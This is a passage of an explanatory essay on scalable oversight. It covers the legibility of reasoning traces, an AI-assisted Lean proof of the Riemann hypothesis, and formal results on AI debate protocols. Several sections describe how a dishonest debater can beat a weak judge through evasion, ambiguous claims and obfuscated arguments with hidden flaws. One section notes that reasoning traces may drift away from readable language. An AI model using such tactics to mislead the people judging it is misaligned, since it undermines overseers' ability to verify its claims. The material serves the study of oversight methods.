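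Both findings can be right. A grader scoring readability may give full marks to a long trace made of clear sentences, while a person trying to follow all its false starts gets lost. The ratings also don't show that the traces were useful because they were hard to read. The models may instead have learned from the additional steps in R1's long traces.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead used weaker AI models as readers. They gave a weak model the first few per cent of a strong model's trace, asked it to finish the problem, and recorded whether its answer was right. They repeated this with increasingly long portions and averaged the results. A trace scores well if a weak reader can use it early on. By contrast, a trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" is short and clear but shows none of the work.

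A test of 84,396 traces from 12 open models covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, but its traces ranked second to last for usefulness.

The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for the usefulness of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for usefulness. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17, and the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides accuracy. So it seems a model can be accurate and still write traces that weak readers can use. The models that wrote the shortest traces all ranked in the lower half for usefulness.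 Gemma-3-12B, for example, averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trace, about an eighth as many as the most verbose model, and ranked seventh.

Their measure also helped predict how well weak models could verify a trace in mathematics and logic, though less so when the reasoning depended on facts. Verifying a trace is closer to a judge's task than rating how pleasant the text is to read. But no people took part, and a small language model may need different steps from a human reader.

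*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning traces may also be drifting away from readable language. It proposes that developers regularly publish a legibility score from 0 to 4, based on whether someone with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning unaided. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some evidence on legibility, but they define it differently, so it is hard to compare their models or tell whether traces are becoming less legible across the industry.

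### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published no paper with it, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment.

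The comparison with Go fits the way mathematicians confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after checking four things:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what it should.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

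Only the first requires a person to understand any mathematics, and experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Programs could do the rest. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. After reading the short statement, people could leave the 17 million lines to the computer, much as a novice can score a game of Go without following it.

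Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he released the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own computer checks within a day, so he knew the proof was correct well before he could fully explain why. His page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also has a 265-page draft guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

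*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to a single estimate about sums over primes. This breakdown shows readers where to look, but it doesn't yet explain why the estimate holds.

The proof's unnecessary length also made it hard to understand, in addition to any difficulty caused by the mathematics or the checker. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had joked about a written version of more than 250,000 pages. The real one had about 60,000, and he expected most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic colleagues and Claude showed that it could be much shorter by posting a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent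 of the original. Lean accepts both because it checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of its length.

Sernau's team also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. It is four times as long as the compact edition, so here too the shortest version is not the one meant for people to read. But it is still less than a fiftieth as long as the first proof. The team made the proof easier to read by doing more work once the result was secure, without giving up any of the result.

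An earlier AI proof was easier to explain. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within two weeks, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked it, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of the techniques it used. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof introduced no new concepts, so experts could understand it using what they already knew.

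It is hard to tell from the two proofs how much the reward matters, because they come from different companies and models, and one theorem is stronger than the other. AlphaZero, the Diplomacy systems and DeepSeek-R1-Zero differ even more, in their training data, search methods and tasks. A very hard problem may also have no simple solution for any system to find, whatever its reward. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, even the role of the reward is uncertain. A proof checker was used to determine whether the finished proof was valid, but we can't infer from this how Anthropic trained Claude. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes only the reward, as DeepSeek did with its language-consistency reward.

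Mathematicians and philosophers also disagree about how much is missing when a proof is certain but nobody can follow it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should be intelligible and shareable. Someone who understands a proof can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, whereas someone who relies on Lean has to trust software. They seem right about understanding, but "empty" is too strong, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks and mathematicians can now safely build on the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities want both certainty and understanding, and look forward to others explaining the proof's new ideas.

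Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, extended the method to a wider family of functions. The summary describes the core of the method in a few lines: bound a single determinant from above and below, note that the main terms agree, and use what remains to control a sum over primes. Axiom Math builds AI systems for mathematics, so the extension doesn't establish that any person understood the proof well enough to adapt it.

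## Formal results: how a judge can decide an argument too large to follow

Mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis if a program checked every line. No such program exists for most questions that people would want to settle by debate, and no judge could read an argument that long. Theorists have therefore studied how much of an argument a judge has to check when two strong debaters disagree about it. They have proved that the judge has to check very little, provided the debaters and the judge behave as the proofs assume.

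### From answering to judging

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, *H*, which reads the question and the debate and outputs yes or no. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. This limit roughly models a judge with limited time.

Without help, *H* can answer only questions in the class P, the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time program can solve. If one system can show *H* evidence, *H* can also decide questions in NP, where every yes answer has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, solving a huge sudoku may take an impossibly long search, but checking a completed grid is easy.

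In a debate, Alice has an opponent, Bob. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and *H* decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if there is an *x* such that *H* says yes for every *y*. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A program could try one line of play after another, reusing the same memory each time, but this would take an astronomical amount of time.

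The theorem of Irving and colleagues is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof takes two sentences because a textbook result does most of the work. Computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question *q* in the form

there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes

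where *H* is fast. This is already a debate. Alice chooses the statements after "there is" and Bob chooses the ones after "for every". If the answer to the question is yes, Alice has a winning move at every turn, and if it is no, Bob does. The judge runs *H* once, on the single line of argument that the debaters produced.

The theorem lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Developers have to work with the people they can hire and the models they can train. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the result as a reason to hope that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, will limit debate.

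### Seven primes up to sixteen

Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. The judge does not want to test all sixteen numbers, so Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven instead of six, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

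| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Correct split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, which shows the claim is false, so Alice loses. If she had placed the extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have challenged her there.

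The judge only had to do four small additions and test one number. With about a million numbers, Alice would have to split the range 20 times, and the judge would still test only one number. Bob's help makes this possible. If Alice had handed over a list of a million numbers with one wrongly marked as prime, a judge testing a number at random would have had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake.

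The judge now knows that seven is wrong but doesn't yet know whether six is right. To win with six, Alice must give the correct count for every range Bob disputes, until the judge checks a single number and finds she was right about it. That number is weak evidence about the other fifteen, so the judge has good reason to believe the total only if Bob would have found any false count.

The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state of the system at the midpoint and at the end, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about one step. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if the simulation involves chance. Alice could then choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable, and checking a single step would not reveal the manipulation.

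### Lemma 23.8

Numbers are an easy case because the judge knows what a prime is. Irving and colleagues' hardest case is a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters keep going until they reach the inference about free functors. Alice accepts its three premises but denies its conclusion.

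A judge who knows no category theory can still settle this by looking at the form of the inference. Suppose a blick is the left dax of a wug, there is only one wug, and a wug has only one left dax. Then there is only one blick, whatever these words mean, so Alice loses.

She might try to escape by rejecting one of the premises too, then whatever Bob offers in support of it, and so on until the debate runs out of time. But by naming the *first* mistake, she accepted everything before page 1729, and she cannot take that back without losing. If she had said only that the proof contained a mistake somewhere, the judge could not have held her to accepting any particular part of it.

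The judge has checked a step without comprehending it. This is safe only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and the judge cannot tell whether it does. For instance, mathematicians often call something "unique" when they mean that any two examples have the same structure, not that only one exists. If Alice complained that Bob had switched between the two senses, the judge would have to decide whether the switch mattered, and could not do so from the form of the inference alone.

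### Judges who see three statements at a time

A judge may also lose track of a long debate even if every step is easy. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can keep only three statements out of a hundred in mind. The theorem still holds for this judge as long as each statement can be of polynomial size, because the debaters can then repeat whatever the next step depends on. In the third round of the prime debate, the judge needs to know that Alice counted two primes from 13 to 16 and how she now splits them, but doesn't need to remember that the dispute began with sixteen numbers.

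People's arguments about most things are harder to compress. In the holiday debate, each statement makes sense only with the ones before it. A debater could repeat the earlier statements each time, but each new statement would then grow with the argument, and one of "polynomial size" may be far too long for a person to follow.

There is a little evidence that people find this kind of judging difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

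### Twenty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

Their main method is a form of cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up the three bits at that gate, and checks them. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and Alice wrote 1, she has lost. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most

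log₂ *s* + 3 bits

A circuit with a million gates therefore needs about 23 bits, 20 to locate the gate and three to check it.

If the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits in the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* of them. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits. Some multiple of log *n* is also enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. *Debate is efficient with your time* says that a million-bit question takes about 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. The formula allows up to 43 bits if the circuit has *n*² gates and up to 63 if it has *n*³, which is still a tiny fraction of the million.

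But a judge who reads only 23 bits will not understand the argument. Alice's side of the debate may also be enormous, because she has to write out the whole computation. Like the 2018 theorem, the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can read so few bits when the debaters are realistic, or when the judge is an opaque system like a language model. A person is opaque in the same way, since nobody can write out human judgement as a circuit for Bob to point at.

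### Debaters with limited computing power

Assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power is a serious problem, because pointing out an error can take far more work than making one. Alice can make up a prime count without calculating anything, but Bob could dispute her counts only because he knew the correct ones. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, or about a quadrillion when *n* is 100.

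Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) requires that the honest debater can always win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Winning should not take the honest debater much more computation than solving the problem itself.

They also change the role of human judgement by making the judge a simple program that can ask people questions. Nobody knows how people arrive at their answers. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say. Only the judge asks real people, so the number of questions it asks measures the human labour required.

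The motivating example is a contract written by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but having lawyers read every draft the model produces in training would be too expensive. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the entire process of checking the contract, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step with people's help. The number of human judgements is the same for a ten-page contract as for a ten-thousand-page one. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, and these copies cannot coordinate their answers.

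This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a version for judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

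The number of raters needed depends on *K*, which measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final result. If the chance that a person answers yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of reaching a given conclusion shifts by less than *K* percentage points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task, so the protocol is worthwhile only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

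The constant number of human judgements can still be very large. The published protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and takes 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples of human judgement at the disputed step, which is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. With that many samples, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so developers would have to repeat the debate to be confident of the result. These constants are probably much larger than necessary, and the authors' computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem shows how the required work grows, but it does not show that the work is feasible.

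The guarantees also require an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Without one, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that the honest debater cannot find.

### Why an opponent is needed at all

If a task has an exact mathematical definition, a single system can convince a weak judge of any true answer in PSPACE. The judge asks random questions that a liar is very unlikely to answer consistently. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that this classic result does not carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement, because the method requires access to the inner workings of the computation. The debate theorem does carry over, so adding an opponent makes up for the lack of an exact definition of what people want.

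Chen and colleagues nevertheless doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. They show that one system is enough if changing a small share of the human judgements behind the result would not alter it. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgements. On the order of 100 checks are enough if more than 1% of the judgements would have to change to alter the result. They think it is natural to require this robustness, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not worth much. If a result depends on every judgement, the judge would have to check them all.

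*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar condition into debate. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers in a field support some statistical assumption. If this is false, at most 49 of them do. If Alice claims the support of 66, she must be wrong about at least 17, so even if Bob doesn't know where the errors are, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random. If she claims only 50, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win instead by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

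The savings grow when each paper's reliability depends on further evidence. With three levels of 99 sub-claims each, there are 970,299 items at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, he reaches a false item in one debate out of 64, so he would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. Each debate ends with a person judging one item. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does, whereas an earlier protocol for the same kind of problem guaranteed honesty only on average.

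Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. If the best available argument for a true claim depends on each of its many parts, a judge who checks only a few of them cannot safely accept it.

### People who check wrongly

Most of these results assume that whatever people say counts as correct and that the judge never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in their September 2026 work, in which a person questions a single model. The person repeatedly asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it after enough checks pass.

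Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the greatest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- *c* is the least chance that the person does the check correctly.
- *a* is the least chance that an honest model supplies what the check requires.

A false claim is caught if the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). For *n* similar checks, this gives two bounds:

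chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

The bound on a false claim's chance of passing holds however cleverly the model adapts its answers. That bound falls as the number of checks, *n*, increases, so extra checks protect the person from false claims. They also make a true claim less likely to pass, because each check is another chance for it to fail by accident.

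The worked example is a model's claim to have multiplied two matrices (grids of numbers), each with 20 rows and 20 columns. The person could redo the multiplication, which takes 15,600 arithmetic steps even with a calculating tool, or use a shortcut that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. In the shortcut, the person chooses a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the model's answer. If the model is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Five checks take 11,700 steps in total.

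Zhang and colleagues want to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. They assume that *a* is 0.99 and that the person does each short check correctly about 99% of the time, but gets the full multiplication right only 93.8% of the time. Their formulas then give these bounds:

| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
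| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 random checks | 1.6% | 89.4% |

Only five checks meet both targets, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%.

Their conference schedule example shows what happens when each check reveals little. The schedule has 100 requirements and may violate just one. If the judge checks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to meet the 5% target. Even a valid schedule would almost never pass that many, and checking each requirement once would take only 100. An opponent who had noticed that a speaker was due in two places at once could point to the clash, and the judge would have to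 compare only two entries. However, the judge would then depend on the opponent to notice the clash.

No people took part in this research, so the values of *a* and *c* are guesses. The authors ran simulations in which a second model questioned the first, but the questions were open-ended rather than prescribed checks. On 513 very hard exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers unchanged, and only 25% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at questioning GPT-5.5, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. Neither result tests the theorems, but questioning a model seems to protect the judge only if the questions are real checks.

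### Debaters who have to learn

All this work assumes that the debaters already know how to argue before the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debate is a training method, so a winning strategy is useful only if the debaters can find it. They also doubt that PSPACE is the right way to think about AI's advantage over people. They think AI systems are more likely to be ahead because they have learned facts that people haven't than because they can solve the hardest computational problems.

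In their model, one debater proposes an answer and the other argues against it. Neither knows exactly how the judge reacts to arguments. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but never the correct answer.

A simple example shows how learning can fail. The debaters face the same question repeatedly, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the opponent replies, while the weak one leads the judge to believe the opponent. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, an opponent who agrees with it will let it win forever.

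If the opponent cares only about its worst possible record, all strategies are equally good, including never objecting, because a proposer with the decisive argument could beat it every time. Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. The opponent then objects every time, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right answer. In practice, an opponent trained by self-play would probably learn that objecting sometimes wins, so the problem is mainly a warning about how to define success.

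Their other example is harder to dismiss. On some problems, even with the improved objective, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that developers explore cooperation. But the cooperating debaters in their model both aim to find the correct answer, and developers cannot directly reward this when they don't know the answer themselves. Irving and colleagues made the debaters rivals for this reason.

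Lechner and colleagues also show that learning from debate can be very sensitive to the judge's mistakes, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where a system guesses and is then told the answer, *k* wrong answers from the teacher cause about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms. In debate, a problem that leads to *d* mistakes with a perfect judge can lead to a number proportional to *k* × *d* when the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. If the judge gets an average of 1,000 verdicts wrong, no strategy can keep the debaters' average below 1,500 mistakes.

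## Where narrowing fails: hidden flaws, informal concepts and predictable human error

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could tell which of Alice's counts was wrong, her claim divided into smaller claims whose meaning nobody disputed, and the judge divided 15 by 3 correctly. Many debates would go wrong because the honest debater could not find the mistake, the argument did not divide into parts the judge could assess, or the judge got the last question wrong. Researchers have proposed at least a partial remedy for each problem, but the remedies work only for certain kinds of argument.

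### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge, many of them about physics problems. When the dishonest side found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers required both sides to state explicit claims and pursue one disputed claim per round. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and chose a convenient meaning later. In response, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what was said afterwards.

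One tactic survived all these repairs. The dishonest debater finds a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about an even chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it implies the false answer. At least one of these statements must be wrong, but nobody knows which, not even the dishonest debater. The opponent has to guess which one to challenge, and the dishonest debater defends the challenged statement in the same way. If there is a single flaw and each guess has an even chance of being right, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right in all of the first ten rounds.

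Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. The judge has time to check one step. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, so they can only pick one at random, which exposes the flaw in 1 debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge checks a sound step and sees no reason to reject the argument.

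The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a true conclusion may also need 100 steps. A dishonest opponent can then claim, as the honest one did, that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding one sound step raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 50.3%. It would take about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw by random challenges. The judge would do better to check all 100 steps once, but that would make the debate unnecessary.

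A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick computer test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, and cites the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the smaller factor by answering about a thousand such questions.

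Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof of the test would be easy to find, whereas a missing factor would not. Failure to find a mistake would then support the first argument but not the second. However, mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics problems were harder, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they studied and saw no obvious feature that distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

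People deliberately constructed these arguments, so the study shows that the tactic exists but not how often AI debaters would learn it. Barnes and Christiano were less sure how much the tactic helps in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater has easier ways to confuse people there. But they drew a general conclusion, which later theorists have largely accepted, that if debaters cannot be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find any flaw in it. This is true of short arguments and of arguments that would be wrong only if they contained many errors. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

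Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when the AI system's own reasoning is short, translating it into such steps may make it too long for any system to write out. In that case, the debaters can explore only part of the argument, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

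### Estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) moves the job of finding mistakes from one debater to the other. In earlier protocols, Bob had to point to a flaw in Alice's argument. Here, he only estimates how likely her claims are to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

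The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim they came from.
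4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stakes for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses the same amount. Bob's gains and losses mirror hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's estimate for it. The stakes rise each round.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimate.

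In the obfuscated argument with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the person judges the step true, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is the false one. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has resisted the argument without knowing which step is false.

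But Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and Alice needs some way to defend it. If all 100 steps are true, she gains only 0.01, which is a very weak training signal. She does much better with an argument whose conclusion holds even if some of its steps are wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If he doesn't want to single any out, he has to give each at most a 75% chance of being right. Alice, who knows that they are sound, picks any of them and gains at least 0.25.

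| Alice's argument | Bob's estimate for each step or study | Alice's average gain from the final check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 essential steps, one false, nobody knows which | 99% | 0 |
| 100 essential steps, all true | 99% | 0.01 |
| 40 of 60 studies in favour, all 40 sound | 75% | 0.25 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the property that protects the third argument stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

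chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the conclusion is, and is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for the chain of steps. When ρ is small, Bob cannot be badly wrong about the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about some subclaim. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that, when Bob's estimates conflict with each other or with the person's verdict, an honest Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

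In software review, for example, finding a bug by reading code is difficult, but a reviewer can often tell which parts are likely to have bugs and ask for tests. In this protocol, Bob can give the risky parts low probabilities of being correct, and Alice has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is convincing. If the code fails in a way that neither of them can identify, she cannot show that any of his doubts are unreasonable.

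Alice needs a stable argument to win when she is right, but Bob can win on average against false arguments whether or not they are stable. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions because it cannot distinguish their arguments from obfuscated ones. An ordinary mathematical proof is usually as unstable as an argument can be, since one bad step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate for less exact subclaims.

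The theorem about Bob shows only that for any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who can limit her gains with a bounded amount of extra computation. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. Whether training would find a similar Bob is an open question. The bound on his extra computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a single split. This factor is already about a billion when *q* is 10, so Alice would have to split a 100-step argument in several stages.

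### What the October 2026 protocol adds

Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but drop Bob's probabilities. As in their example of the 99 papers, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random to examine next. How often he picks each one depends on how much the conclusion relies on it, which he can calculate from the argument's structure without knowing whether any subclaim is true.

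In theory, this makes Bob much easier to train, because in the new protocol he can follow the same honest procedure against any Alice. In prover-estimator debate, his best strategy depends on Alice's, perhaps in a complicated way, so he has to keep adapting as she learns.

Their optimality result shows why nobody should expect a cleverer set of rules to remove the need for stability. Suppose a judge has the help of an honest Bob, who can see the entire argument but can learn what people think of a step only by asking them. If the argument has *d* levels and each level has sensitivity ρ, then to be right with probability at least 1 − δ whether the conclusion is true or false, they must ask at least

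(1 − 2δ) × ρ^*d*

questions. For three levels with a sensitivity of 4, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 questions. For a single level of 100 essential steps, it takes at least 90, so the judge has to check nearly everything. More rounds of debate or a better way of choosing steps cannot get around this limit.

The result does not apply if Bob can already predict what people would say about a step, or can recognise a bad step. Real debaters would have learned a great deal about both. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that Bob could exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't have a protocol that does so. A protocol could also get around the limit by using more knowledge of how human judgement works, instead of treating it as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this as completely as with a computer program,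 whose code the judge can inspect.

### Concepts and evidence that don't come apart

All these protocols assume that an argument ends in questions people can answer. In Irving and colleagues' example of the free functor, the judge could replace every technical term with a nonsense word and still see that the conclusion followed. But a judge can't assess a claim such as "this study has a serious methodological flaw" from its form alone, and one who has never worked in the field may not know what counts as serious.

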